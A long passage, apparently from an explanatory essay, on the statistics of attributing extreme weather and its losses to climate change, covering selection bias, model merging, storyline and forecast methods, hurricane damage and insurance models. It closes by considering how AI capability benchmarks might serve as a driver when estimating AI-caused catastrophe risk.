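They measured the bias in return levels and return periods, not in the probability ratio, which event attribution studies usually emphasize. The bias could raise or lower the ratio. In the earlier example, where global temperature was flat for 50 years and then rose for 50, a final value three standard deviations above the fitted line would raise the slope by about two-thirds of its standard error. The steeper slope increases the ratio, but the same value also makes the tail look heavier, which reduces the ratio. A good reason not to rely on observations alone is that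 climate model runs do not have this timing bias, because nobody waited for an extreme before ending them.

A related bias arises when researchers watch many places and study the one where something happens. If an event has a return period of m years at each of S independent places, the return period of such an event somewhere is

1/[1 − (1 − 1/m)^S]

or roughly m/S, the approximation behind the earlier estimates of how often heat like that of 2021 should occur somewhere in the world. For places with linked weather, S becomes an effective number of independent places. Miralles and Davison estimated it at about 1.43 for a study of heat around Phalodi in India, which would turn a 100-year event into a 70-year one. Whether to make this correction depends on the purpose. The people of Phalodi need the return period for Phalodi, but someone who is surprised by the heat there should consider all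 the other places that could have surprised her.

Selection can also distort the overall picture from many studies. The Breakthrough Institute's *Do Climate Attribution Studies Tell the Full Story?* argues that a cascade of selection effects biases the field's collective output. Researchers study disasters that happened, and warming makes heat waves more common and cold spells rarer, so the sample will contain too many events that warming made more likely. This is a reasonable objection to treating the share of studies that find an effect as the share of extremes that climate change has worsened, but it does not mean the estimate for any particular heat wave is wrong. To measure how extremes have changed overall, researchers have to use records that were not chosen because a disaster occurred, as in the pooled studies of thousands of rain gauges.

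### Merging results that disagree

An attribution study with ten climate models may produce ten different ratios. Some of the spread is sampling error, which varies with the number of runs, and some comes from real differences between the models. Haufs and colleagues examined how World Weather Attribution separates the two and combines the results.

Researchers combine the models' estimates using the logarithm of the probability ratio, so that doubling and halving count as equal and opposite changes. Let σ be the standard deviation of one model's sampling error and τ the standard deviation of the true differences between models. The best weight for each model is 1/(σ² + τ²). If all m models have the same σ, they get equal weights, and the combined estimate has variance (σ² + τ²)/m.

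With invented values of 0.3 for sampling error (σ) and 0.4 for disagreement between models (τ), the variance for a single model is 0.25, and its 95 per cent interval extends from the estimated ratio divided by 2.7 to the ratio multiplied by 2.7. Using ten models reduces this factor to about 1.4. Unlimited runs of a single model would remove σ but leave τ, so the factor would still be 2.2. Once sampling error is smaller than the disagreement between models, researchers gain more from adding models than from adding runs.

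Haufs and colleagues found that World Weather Attribution's method loses most of this gain. Its formula for the variance of the merged models is too large by a factor of m, the number of models, so ten models that agree give an interval about as wide as one model does. The method then doubles the variance when it combines the models with observations. It also weights the observations by the width of their interval, so if the upper limit is infinite, they get effectively zero weight.

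To measure the consequences, the researchers simulated 1,000 attribution studies resembling the one on Storm Boris, each with two sets of observations, ten models and a true probability ratio of about 2.6. In 39 per cent of the studies, the upper limit from observations was infinite, so the merged result from the existing method depended almost entirely on the models.

They compared this method with a version that corrects the variances and with a new approach that merges the parameters of the fitted curves and calculates the ratio only at the end. They calculated intervals for the new approach in two ways. One resamples the climate models, and the other also simulates new data from each model's fitted curve.

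| Method | Share of 95% intervals that contained the true ratio | Typical upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| World Weather Attribution's method | 100% | 22 |
| Same method with corrected variances | 92% | 2.1 |
| Merging parameters, resampling models | 88% | 1.9 |
| Merging parameters, resampling models and simulating new data | 94% | 2.3 |

The interval always contained the truth, but it was so wide that it would often fail to show that human influence had raised the risk. This happened with Storm Boris itself, where the effect was not statistically significant under World Weather Attribution's method but was under both the corrected version and the new approach. All three used the same data and climate models and differed only in how they merged them.

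Merging parameters also had the smallest bias. The fitted curve can give ratios for other amounts of rain and other counterfactual temperatures without a new analysis. The corrected version of the old method had about three times as much bias but less random scatter, so its overall error was about the same. Haufs and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours merging parameters, because they generated the artificial differences between models in those same parameters.

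All these methods assume that the models' errors are independent and average zero. If all ten models underestimate how much rain increases with warming, the merged interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong value, and the spread between models will not reveal the error. Only a comparison with observations, or with a method that does not use the same models, could reveal it.

### What the National Academies recommended

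In its 2026 report, the National Academies committee called for more studies that apply several attribution methods to the same event. Davide Faranda, a climate physicist at France's National Center for Scientific Research, told Inside Climate News that confidence grows when independent methods produce similar results. The size of that increase should depend on how independent the methods are. Two statistical analyses of the same ten models share those models' errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a long observational record.

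The committee also recommended that programmes producing rapid studies undergo periodic peer review. These programmes publish within days of a disaster, too soon for a journal to review each study first, but reviewers can examine the standard procedure between disasters. Reviewers might have noticed the inflated variances in the merging formula sooner. Approving the procedure in advance also leaves researchers less freedom to adjust their methods after seeing the event.

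According to VX News, the committee also wants common frameworks and a consistent way of reporting uncertainty, so that readers can compare studies. That would help with cases like Storm Boris, where whether the effect was significant depended on the choice of formula. Studies will still be hard to compare when their methods estimate different things. For example, a storyline study takes the weather pattern as given and estimates how much warming added to the rain, so it can find a clear effect even when the change in the storm's probability is uncertain.

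## Explaining an event's severity without estimating its frequency

*The need for multi-method extreme event attribution* (Thompson, Ermis and Athanase, 2026) compares several studies of Storm Boris. One, a storyline study, took the storm's winds as given and found that 1.3 °C of global warming had made the rain 9 per cent heavier, which is about the increase expected from the physics of water vapour. World Weather Attribution reached a similar estimate, 7 per cent, but also had to estimate how often such rain falls with and without warming, which is much harder.

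Researchers can build a storyline by "nudging" a climate model, which means continually pulling its simulated winds towards the observed ones while letting temperature and moisture evolve freely. They run the model once with today's greenhouse gases and oceans and once with pre-industrial ones. Much the same storm crosses the same countries on the same days in both simulations, but it drops more rain in the warmer one.

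Shepherd (2016), in *A common framework for approaches to extreme event attribution*, compares explaining an event's severity to an accident investigation, in which investigators work out how each factor contributed to one crash. One such study of the 2011 heat wave and drought in Texas found that most of the excess heat came from natural variability, mainly a lack of rain linked to unusual Pacific temperatures. Human-caused warming contributed about 0.7 °C, or 20 per cent of the excess. Investigators might similarly work out how each factor contributed to an incident involving AI.

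### What is gained and lost by fixing the weather

Fixing the weather pattern removes most of the noise. At the invented weather station, 1.5 °C of warming gave a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.75, mostly because the weather pattern differs from year to year. If days with the same pattern varied by only 0.5 °C, the ratio for those days would be 3. The researcher also doesn't need to estimate the shape parameter, because she is comparing two temperatures rather than two tiny probabilities.

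In return, she learns nothing about whether the pattern itself has become more common. Let D be the pattern and E the extreme, and suppose that E happens only when D does. Shepherd's argument starts from the fact that

P(E) = P(D) × P(E given D)

The probability ratio is therefore the ratio for the pattern multiplied by the ratio for the extreme given the pattern. Suppose a stalled high-pressure system used to occur in one summer in 20 and brought dangerous heat in 10 per cent of those summers. If warming has raised that share to 40 per cent, the conditional ratio is 4. If the pattern is as common as before, dangerous heat has gone from once in 200 years to once in 50. If the pattern has become three times as common, the probability ratio is 12. If it has become a fifth as common, the probability ratio is 0.8, so dangerous heat is rarer than it was even though it is more likely whenever the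 pattern occurs.

Shepherd would assume that the pattern's frequency has not changed unless there is strong reason to think it has. Theory, observations and models broadly agree about how warming affects temperature and moisture, but they often disagree about winds. He would rather report these effects separately than mix a fairly reliable number with an unreliable one. This is a sensible way to report results, but the pattern's frequency may still have changed. If Mann is right that stalled waves in the jet stream have tripled, a storyline of one of those summers would omit a large part of the human contribution. In one of Shepherd's own examples, projections of how much drier Mediterranean winters will become, changes in circulation explain about 85 per cent of the average drying across models.

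### Rerunning a forecast in a cooler world

A climate model that has never produced anything like the event is a poor tool for studying it. Leach, Roberts and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts*. They studied the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave using the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts model, which had predicted the heat more than a week ahead.

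They reran its forecasts with carbon dioxide at the pre-industrial level of 285 parts per million, after removing the estimated human-caused warming from the ocean and restoring the lost sea ice. They also ran forecasts with the same changes in the opposite direction, to represent a warmer future. Running both matters because, as Shepherd points out, an extreme usually requires many conditions to coincide, so almost any disturbance to the starting conditions will weaken it. If the heat wave weakens in the cooler world and strengthens in the warmer one, the disturbance alone can't explain both changes.

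A forecast of a few days gives the atmosphere little time to adjust to a cooler ocean, so Leach and colleagues scaled up each result according to how much the world's land had cooled in the rerun. If the land had cooled by 0.8 °C, for example, they would double the effect on the heat wave, because human influence has warmed the land by about 1.6 °C.

| Start of the forecast | Contribution of human influence to the peak temperature |
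|---|---|
| 3 days ahead | 1.5 °C (1.3 to 1.7) |
| 11 days ahead | 0.7 °C (0.1 to 1.3) |
| 1 May, about two months ahead | 1.2 °C (0.8 to 1.6) |
| All forecasts combined | 1.3 °C (0.7 to 1.6) |

The peak was about 7 °C above the hottest day of a typical year, so human influence accounted for less than a fifth of the excess. The 3-day forecast is in effect a storyline, because its starting conditions already contain most of the weather pattern. The forecast started in May barely constrains the summer's weather, so it can also show whether such heat has become more likely.

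Leach and colleagues estimated that human influence had made the event 8 times as likely, with an interval from 2 to 50. The May forecast alone gave a factor of 5. These estimates are subject to the difficulties of rare-event statistics, since no run of the May forecast reached the observed temperature and the researchers had to fit a curve to the tail and extrapolate. The estimate of 8 is far below World Weather Attribution's factor of at least 150, but within the very wide interval that Philip and colleagues got from observations alone. It may be too low, since Leach and colleagues did not remove the effects of warming from the soil, and they used only one forecast model.

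### Machine-learned weather models

Some recent weather models are neural networks that have learned from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes. They produce a global forecast in minutes on an ordinary computer. *AI-driven weather forecasts enable anticipated attribution of extreme events* (Jiménez-Esteve, Barriopedro and colleagues, 2024) used one of these models, FourCastNet-v2, to study the heat wave that struck Spain and Portugal in August 2018. The study compared forecasts made from the observed conditions one to five days ahead with forecasts made after subtracting the human-caused changes in temperature and moisture estimated by ten climate models. The heat wave was about 1.5 °C hotter with human influence. Because this method takes so little computing, forecasters could publish such a result before the heat arrived.

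The forecasts were about 1 °C too cool on average. If that error is the same in both worlds, it cancels out of the difference. A more serious concern is that the network was trained on recent weather but was used to predict the weather of a cooler world. *Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves* (2024) says that most models of this kind extrapolate poorly to different climates. Jiménez-Esteve and colleagues got similar results from a second network, but that is limited reassurance if both networks have the same weakness.

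Loer, Schillinger and Sippel (2026), in *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning*, instead trained a network on 90 runs of a climate model, so its training data covered the same region at different levels of global warming. Given a weather pattern and a level of warming, the network generates a range of possible temperatures across Europe. They tested it on nudged simulations of a pre-industrial world that were not in its training data. Its typical error was 0.91 °C, only slightly higher than the 0.84 °C for the present-day world.

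The network estimated that, given the pattern of 11 August 2003, human influence had made the heat over France 1.3 °C more intense and 5.7 times as likely. The second figure is a conditional ratio, like the 4 in the example of the stalled high-pressure system, so it shouldn't be compared with the fourfold increase that Stott and colleagues estimated for hot summers in general. It is also less certain than the first, because heat that extreme was rare or absent in the network's 100 samples of the cooler world. Both figures depend on a single climate model.

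### The Russian heat wave of 2010

In July 2010 a high-pressure system stalled over western Russia, and the month was more than 5 °C hotter than average. About 55,000 people died. A team led by Randall Dole concluded that the heat wave was "mainly natural in origin". Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou then reported an 80 per cent probability that the July record would not have occurred without recent warming, and said this contradicted Dole's result.

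Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012) showed in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* that both approaches could be right. They ran a climate model on volunteers' home computers, 1,600 times for the 1960s and 1,200 times for the 2000s. Heat like that of 2010 had a return period of 99 years in the 1960s and 33 years in the 2000s. A 33-year heat wave had become about 1 °C hotter. Warming therefore accounted for about a fifth of the 5 °C excess, but for two-thirds of the risk in the 2000s.

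The two fractions differ because a small shift matters more the further out in the tail an event is. The height of a bell curve at a distance x from its centre is proportional to exp(−x²/2σ²). Moving the centre by a small amount δ towards the event raises the height there by a fraction of about

xδ/σ² = (δ/x) × (x/σ)²

δ/x is the share of the event's size due to the shift. Shepherd points out that for an event three standard deviations above average (x/σ = 3), a shift that accounts for 1 per cent of the event's size makes it about 9 per cent more frequent.

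Otto and colleagues call their numbers illustrative. Their model was 3 °C too hot over western Russia and its weather patterns varied too much, so the result depends on how they corrected these errors. They also compared two decades rather than worlds with and without human influence. They got a similar result from observations, in which the warming trend made the heat three to four times as likely. But they used observations only from 1950 onward, partly because many weather stations had moved from city centres to airports before then, and Dole's team had found no significant trend in July temperatures over 130 years. The increase in probability is therefore less certain than the principle that the two answers are compatible.

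### The burden of proof

Scientists have usually assumed that climate change had no effect on an event unless the evidence showed otherwise. Shepherd argues that for extremes driven by unusual winds, scientists who account honestly for the uncertainty will tend to conclude "no effect detected". In 2015, he, Kevin Trenberth and John Fasullo proposed starting instead from the known effects of warmer air and seas and asking how large they were in each event.

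The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the historian Naomi Oreskes took up the dispute in *Climate Change Attribution*, arguing that scientists who insist on avoiding false alarms risk understating harm. They developed the point with the philosopher Eric Winsberg in *Severe Weather Event Attribution* (2019), using the idea of inductive risk. How much evidence to demand before accepting a claim depends partly on how bad each kind of error would be, so the choice involves social values as well as statistics.

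Suppose physics gives an 80 per cent probability that warming has intensified some kind of storm. A researcher tests the record with a 5 per cent false alarm rate and 12 per cent power, as in Emanuel's hurricane simulation, and finds nothing significant. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the storms have intensified is now

(0.8 × 0.88)/(0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.79

Someone who reported only "no effect detected" would badly mislead the public. But a sceptic who started at 50 per cent would end at 48 per cent. A test this weak barely changes either one's estimate, so their disagreement is about the physics.

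Critics object to storylines because a conditional claim assumes part of what has to be shown, namely that the same weather would have occurred without human influence. In *Juliana v. United States*, a lawsuit against the US government over climate change, Trenberth used storylines to argue that warming had harmed or would harm the plaintiffs. The government's expert witness replied that Trenberth had failed to connect his conditional approach to the plaintiffs' local circumstances.

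The objection is sound when someone uses a storyline to claim that a disaster has become more likely. It is much weaker against the claim that warming added 9 per cent to the rain from a particular storm, because that claim is explicitly conditional and rests on physics that scientists have tested in many other ways. Thompson and colleagues say that frequency studies have their own bias, because grouping together events with different causes tends to make them falsely rule out a role for climate change. Lloyd (2022) suggests in lecture slides that a method combining both approaches makes errors in both directions, which tend to balance out. That might help the average of many studies, but it wouldn't correct the error in any one of them.

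### Assessing a risk before detecting a signal

Emanuel distinguishes between detecting a signal and assessing a risk. His example of pure detection is the search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space predicted by general relativity. As far as anyone knows, they have no effect on human welfare, so physicists could safely wait for extraordinary statistical significance before announcing in 2016 that they had found them. Extreme weather harms people, and Emanuel argues that its risks must be assessed largely without statistically significant trends, using theory and models.

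In his own field, for example, scientists can use ordinary climate data to calculate the upper limit that ocean and atmospheric temperatures set on a hurricane's wind speed. When they divide each storm's peak wind by the limit for that time and place, the results always follow the same distribution. If warming raises the limit by 5 per cent, peak winds should therefore rise by about 5 per cent too, and a larger share of hurricanes will become major ones, even if the total number stays the same.

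Emanuel calculated in 1987 that greenhouse gases would raise this limit. In 2020, researchers reported that the share of major hurricanes had increased in satellite data. A coastal planner who insisted on detecting a change before acting would have waited 33 years after Emanuel's prediction. Emanuel is describing the success of his own prediction, though, and a fair test of the approach would also count predictions that failed. The approach also depends on having a theory that makes a definite prediction. No theory does this for the total number of hurricanes, so the planner would have to prepare for either more or fewer.

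## From weather to losses

Coastal planners care about hurricanes because of the people they kill and the property they destroy. Yet a change in hurricanes takes even longer to show up in deaths and damage than in measurements of the storms, because a few disasters account for most of the losses, the amount of property at risk grows every decade, and better buildings and warnings reduce the harm a given storm does.

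### Why damage is noisier than weather

In *Recalibrating Risk*, Liu, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) built a catalogue of simulated Atlantic storms and the losses they would cause. The average tropical storm that reaches land costs about $1 billion, and the average category 5 hurricane, the strongest class, costs about $76 billion. Total losses over a decade therefore depend mostly on whether one or two of the strongest storms hit.

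Suppose a coast has one storm a year on average. Nine storms in ten cost $1 billion and the tenth costs $91 billion, so the average loss is $10 billion and the average squared loss is 829. If the number of storms in a period follows a Poisson distribution with average N, the variance of the total loss is N times the average squared loss. As a share of the expected total, the standard deviation is

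√(829N)/(10N) ≈ √(8.3/N)

The relative standard error of a simple count of N storms is √(1/N). Adding up damage requires about 8.3 times as many storms to reach the same precision. At one storm a year, detecting a 20 per cent rise in frequency would take about 170 years by counting storms and about 1,400 years by adding up damage. Taking logarithms of the losses would reduce the influence of the largest ones, but the result would describe the typical storm rather than the total an insurer has to pay.

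Damage also rises steeply with wind speed. *Global Warming Effects on U.S. Hurricane Damage* (Emanuel, 2011) cites an estimate that U.S. damage varies as the ninth power of wind speed, so winds 5 per cent stronger would do about 55 per cent more damage. On a logarithmic scale, this makes both the signal and the ordinary differences between storms nine times as large, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. The damage record also has noise that the wind record doesn't, because the same storm costs far more in Miami than on an empty stretch of coast.

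### Adjusting old losses for growth

Newman and Noy (2023), in *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change*, cite a World Meteorological Organization figure that reported losses from extreme weather have increased sevenfold since the 1970s. Some of the increase comes from better reporting, and some from population growth and migration to exposed cities and coasts. To remove the effect of growth, researchers normalize each loss, which means estimating what the same storm would cost if it struck today:

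normalized loss = recorded loss × (prices now/prices then) × (wealth per person now/wealth per person then) × (population now/population then)

Suppose a hurricane did $10 million of damage in 1930. If prices have since risen 15-fold, wealth per person has risen fivefold in real terms and the population of the affected counties has risen 20-fold, the normalized loss is $15 billion. Normalization multiplies the recorded loss by 1,500, so modest errors in the three factors can change the result by billions of dollars.

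Under the formula, twice as much property means twice as much damage. It leaves out stricter building codes, flood defences and anything else that makes a house or a town less vulnerable. Normalized losses will understate any increase in the storms' destructive power if protection has improved, and overstate it if wealth has grown faster on the beachfront than in the county as a whole. An error of half a percentage point a year grows to about 70 per cent over 106 years, the length of one widely used record of normalized US hurricane losses. Deaths are even harder to adjust, because forecasts and evacuations can save most of the people a storm would once have killed.

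Researchers can check a normalized loss record against the storm record. Klotzbach (2018) reasons that hurricanes striking the mainland United States have not become more frequent or more intense since 1900, so an unbiased record of normalized losses should have no trend either. However, Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which normalized damage rose by about 1 per cent a year and tripled between 1900 and 2022. Tripling the damage would require winds about 13 per cent stronger, by the ninth-power rule, or three times as many storms. The landfall record is too short to rule out a 20 per cent rise in the number of hurricanes, but a tripling would almost certainly show. Some of the increase in normalized damage therefore probably comes from growth in coastal property that the adjustment missed.

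### How long a trend in damage would take to emerge

In 2011 Ryan Crompton, Roger Pielke Jr. and John McAneney asked when a projected change in Atlantic hurricanes would emerge in normalized US losses. They used a 2010 study by Bender and colleagues that projected 81 per cent more category 4 and 5 hurricanes by 2100 in the average of 18 climate models, but fewer storms overall. As Pielke describes the method, he and his colleagues simulated many possible futures by drawing storms from these projections and losses from the 106-year normalized record. They then looked for the date when the trend in damage emerged.

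For the 18-model average, the projected change in damage would take 260 years to emerge. For individual models, the time ranged from 120 to 550 years, and the smallest changes took the longest. One model's projected 9 per cent decrease in damage, for example, would take more than 500 years.

Bender and colleagues had estimated that the increase in the strongest hurricanes would take 60 years or more to emerge. The increase in damage would take more than four times as long, partly because damage varies more and partly because the increase is smaller. A decline in weak storms would offset some of the harm from the strong ones, so total damage would rise by only about 30 per cent.

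Emanuel thought this method might miss part of the signal. It assumed that landfalls would change in proportion to all Atlantic storms, so it could not allow for shifts in storm tracks. It also sorted storms into five categories, although damage can rise when storms become stronger within a category. This matters most for category 5, which has no upper limit.

He instead used a detailed hurricane model to simulate 5,000 storms striking the United States under the conditions in each of four climate models. From these he generated 1,000 possible centuries of hurricanes for the late 20th-century climate and another 1,000 for the late 21st-century climate. He blended the two sets so that the climate changed steadily over a hundred years. He then ran the storms over a map of insured property, divided into 100 zones. For wind speeds V above 50 knots, the fraction of a zone's property value destroyed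 was

f = v³/(1 + v³), where v = (V − 50)/100

A wind of 75 knots destroys about 1.5 per cent of the value, 100 knots destroys 11 per cent and 150 knots destroys half.

Damage increased in three of the four climate models, and the increase emerged after 40, 113 and 170 years. In the fourth, damage fell slightly, and the change had not emerged after 200 years. The two longer times are less certain because Emanuel had to extend the trend beyond the century he simulated. The 113-year result did not change when he assumed that property was much more fragile, losing half its value at 110 knots.

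Both Emanuel and Crompton's team counted a rise as emerged once fewer than 5 per cent of the simulated histories had a downward trend. As with the lead times for temperature trends, a researcher with a single real history, testing for a rise at the 5 per cent level, would have only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting it at that date. To have an 80 per cent chance, she would have to wait about a third longer, or 53 years instead of 40.

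### Why the risk can change long before the trend emerges

Emanuel also compared the total damage accumulated by a given year in the warming climate with the total in an unchanging one. The two probability distributions separated appreciably in as little as 25 years. That result is a best case for early separation because it came from the model with the shortest emergence time, 40 years.

Suppose the expected total damage over 25 years is $100 billion in an unchanging climate and $120 billion in a warming one, and that both totals follow bell curves with a standard deviation of $30 billion, though real damage is more skewed. The probability that the total exceeds $150 billion rises from about 5 per cent to 16 per cent, so an insurer that such a total would ruin is more than three times as likely to be ruined. But a researcher who treated a total above $150 billion as evidence of a change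 would detect the warming only 16 per cent of the time. The insurer can compare the two distributions because a model simulates thousands of possible histories, while the researcher has only the one that happened.

The two papers are therefore compatible. Crompton's team showed that normalized losses are a very poor guide to whether hurricanes are changing, at least for changes of the size they studied. For many decades, a flat loss record or a few disastrous seasons will be only weak evidence about whether such a change is happening. Emanuel concludes that people making decisions about the next few decades should act on the projected shift in the odds, without waiting for a trend to emerge.

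Pielke thinks Emanuel's results confirm his own, since only one of the four models gave an emergence time of less than a century. He accepts that a signal can exist without being detectable, and leaves it to decision makers to judge whether such a signal matters in practice. But he also argues that no signal should be present today, detectable or not, because the IPCC's latest assessment projects almost no change in the number of category 4 and 5 storms. This argument is weaker, because the projection is for the whole world and, as he notes, the IPCC did not single out the North Atlantic.

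His more serious objection to acting on projections is that they vary widely and that it will take a long time to learn from experience which are right. Emanuel's four models differ on whether damage will rise or fall. A planner who acts on projections should therefore weigh the full range of models, including those in which damage falls, and prefer measures that would be worthwhile under most of them.

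### Attributing damage without waiting for a trend

Impact attribution estimates how much of the harm from extreme weather is due to climate change. Courts are particularly interested in it because they compensate people for deaths and damage. Eos mentions a wrongful death suit against several oil companies over the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, which killed more than 1,400 people. In its 2026 report, the National Academies committee said impact attribution had "significant potential" but was still an emerging area. James Hurrell, the committee's chair, told Claims Journal that the work is very complicated because it depends on much more than attributing the physical event. Researchers also have to know what was in the weather's path and how easily it could be harmed.

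Estrada, Botzen and Tol (2015), in *Economic losses from US hurricanes consistent with an influence from climate change*, looked for a climate signal in US hurricane losses from 1900 to 2005. They used regression to estimate how strongly losses depended on factors such as wealth and population, instead of assuming that losses rise in proportion to them. They found an upward trend that these factors did not explain. According to Climate Signals' summary, climate change could account for $2 billion to $14 billion of the losses in 2005, or 2 to 12 per cent of that year's normalized total.

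A critic quoted by Carbon Brief wondered whether the remaining trend reflected climate change or just a failure to capture the relationship between losses and society. This is a strong objection, because wealth, coastal population and global temperature all rose over the same century. Estrada replied that the study did not prove that climate change had increased losses, but that it meant researchers could not rule out an influence from climate change.

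Newman and Noy estimated losses from individual events rather than from trends. They collected attribution studies covering 185 events and multiplied the damage and deaths from each event by its fraction of attributable risk. If climate change had made a flood twice as likely, for example, they attributed half of its damage and deaths to climate change. They subtracted losses for events that had become less likely, such as cold spells. They then applied the average fraction for each type of event to all the disasters in an international database to estimate the global total.

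For 2000 to 2019, their estimate is $143 billion a year, about $90 billion for deaths and $53 billion for damage. The figure for deaths depends on the value placed on a life, about $7 million. A few disasters account for much of the total here too. The attributed cost was $24 billion in 2001 and $620 billion in 2008, when Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar, so 2008 accounts for more than a fifth of the 20-year total.

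In the published *Peer Review File*, a referee asked whether a 25 per cent increase in an event raises its cost by a similar amount. Newman and Noy replied that they did not assume this. If climate change accounts for a quarter of the probability of each event, then over many events about a quarter happened because of it, and the full cost of those events is attributed to climate change.

This reasoning works for a large group of events if each has the right fraction. But attribution studies usually examine exceptional events, and the fraction can depend on how exceptional they are. At the invented weather station, warming accounts for about 85 per cent of the risk of a 37 °C year but only 60 per cent of the risk of a 34 °C year. Applying an average from the worst heat waves to all heat waves would therefore attribute too much to warming. Newman and Noy checked their result by using the median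 fraction for each type of event, which raised it to $167 billion. A few very high fractions therefore did not inflate the average, but the studied events may still not be typical of the rest.

The method is also unreliable for a single disaster. Newman and Noy attributed $123 billion of the damage from Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma in 2005 to climate change, roughly 9 to 60 times Estrada and colleagues' estimate of climate-related losses from all US hurricanes that year. Differences in coverage and in the value of the dollar could explain only a small part of the gap. As with the Russian heat wave of 2010, a cause can account for most of an event's probability but little of its severity. Estrada and colleagues looked for the part of the damage that followed a rising trend, while Newman and Noy assigned climate change a share of the entire damage, including what slightly weaker storms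 on the same tracks would have done anyway.

The other referee asked them to show how the total changes under different assumptions. They hesitated because readers might mistake a range for a confidence interval. The published paper gives a range of $58 billion to $228 billion, calculated by moving the average fraction for each type of event down or up by one standard deviation. Using separate averages for each continent changed the estimate of storm deaths by 132 per cent, but the average for storms in Asia came from a single study, and the average for floods in Africa came from three.

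Missing data, by contrast, bias the total downward. Noy told National Observer (2023) that figures for heat wave deaths were available only in Europe, and called the total a significant understatement. With errors in both directions, whether the total is too high or too low is hard to say. The National Academies committee recommended further work on the data and models behind impact attribution, especially for the Global South and for disasters that combine or trigger one another.

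*Tracking and attributing losses and damages from extreme weather events globally* (Theokritoff, Sparks and colleagues, 2026) describes the Climate Damage Tracker, a project at Imperial College London that estimates, soon after an event, how much human-caused climate change contributed to cyclone damage or heat deaths. Heat deaths are a good place to start because ordinary summers provide plenty of data on how deaths rise with temperature.

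### Updating an insurance model

Insurers must price next year's hurricane cover whether or not anyone has detected a trend. They usually rely on a catalogue of thousands of simulated years of storms and losses, which reflects the climate of the past few decades. Liu and colleagues, two of whom work for a firm that invests in insurance-linked securities, adjusted such a catalogue to the present climate.

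They used two quantities that can be calculated from ordinary weather data: an index of how favourable conditions are for storms to form, and the upper limit on a hurricane's wind speed that Emanuel uses. They estimated how each had changed with global warming since 1980 and adjusted the values for every year from 1980 to 2025 to the level expected at 1.2 °C of warming. They then simulated how many storms would form under these conditions and how strong the storms would be at landfall. In the simulations, landfalls by category 5 hurricanes increased by 22 per cent and those by weaker hurricanes by at least 13 per cent. Finally, they copied storms in the catalogue until each category had its new frequency.

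| Loss | Increase compared with 1980–2025 |
|---|---|
| Average annual loss | 15% |
| Loss exceeded once in 2 years | 31% |
| Loss exceeded once in 10 years | 11% |
| Loss exceeded once in 100 years | 5% |

The 15 per cent is roughly the increase an insurer would miss by assuming that next year will resemble the average of 1980 to 2025. It doesn't capture the total effect of human influence, because the climate of those years had already warmed. The small increases for the rarest losses are probably too low, since copying storms can't produce one worse than the worst already in the catalogue. When Liu and colleagues compared this shortcut with a full simulation of storms in a warmer climate, the percentage increase in the full simulation grew for rarer losses instead of shrinking.

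The estimates also depend heavily on the number of storms, which is the least certain part of the projection. At 2 °C of warming, the average annual loss increases by 44 per cent in the full model. It increases by 40 per cent if only the number of storms changes, and by 3 per cent if only their intensity changes. Most earlier studies project that the number of storms will stay the same or fall slightly, and with their average projections the loss increases by only 10 per cent.

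Liu and colleagues estimate more storms because they extend the trend since 1980, which may be partly due to cleaner air and natural variability as well as greenhouse gases. The cause of the trend matters less for next year's premium than whether the trend will last. If part of it was a natural fluctuation, the number of storms could fall again, and a premium based on the 15 per cent increase would be too high.

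## What could stand in for forcing, noise and model when the cause is AI

Liu and colleagues could adjust an insurer's catalogue to the present climate because they had a measured driver, decades of weather records and a physical model of how storms form. Someone who wants to know whether AI has made a catastrophe more likely needs a substitute for each. AI researchers have designed several candidates, but for other purposes. Using them the way climate scientists use global temperature or a control run is only an analogy.

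### Measuring the driver

The obvious covariate would be a measure of AI capability. Developers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. By then the best models complete almost every task, so their scores can hardly rise further.

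The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining Epoch AI's results from 41 benchmarks. Models that have taken several benchmarks reveal which ones are harder, and a model gets a higher value if it does well on the harder ones. For each benchmark, a logistic curve gives the score to expect at each level of the index. In its simplest form, the curve is

expected score = 1/[1 + e^(−s(C − D))]

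Here C is the model's index value, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the steepness of the curve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent and rises by about s/4 for each point of the index. When the expected score is 97 per cent, it rises by about 0.03s per point, roughly a ninth as fast, so a nearly saturated benchmark can barely distinguish one strong model from another. The index therefore needs harder benchmarks added regularly.

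Epoch AI sets the index's scale by assigning 130 to one model and 150 to another, and calls a value on its own "an abstract number". A researcher could still fit a slope on an arbitrary scale, just as they could with temperatures in Fahrenheit, but uneven steps would be a problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, as degrees Celsius do, so one more point may mean a small improvement at one level and a huge one at another. Risk might rise smoothly with the index, or it might jump when models master the last step that used to stop attackers, and a record with no catastrophes would be consistent with either.

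Some measures are closer to particular dangers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated cyberattacks. Neither can measure ability far beyond its hardest tasks, and models can approach that limit quickly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent in May 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55 per cent by the autumn of 2025. Anyone relating these scores to yearly losses from cybercrime would have only a few data points before models reached the top of the scale.

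A longer series of benchmark scores would still not show how the scores relate to harm. Murray and colleagues say that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any factor of their risk models, such as the number of attackers.

Measures of use are an imperfect guide to harm, although a capable model does no damage if nobody misuses it. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram militants, who used ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools for purposes including designing explosive devices. But a company's total number of users mostly reflects ordinary work, and developers cannot see what people do with models they run on their own computers. Heavier use also does not necessarily bring more success. In the laboratory trial described below, the participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells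 than the others.
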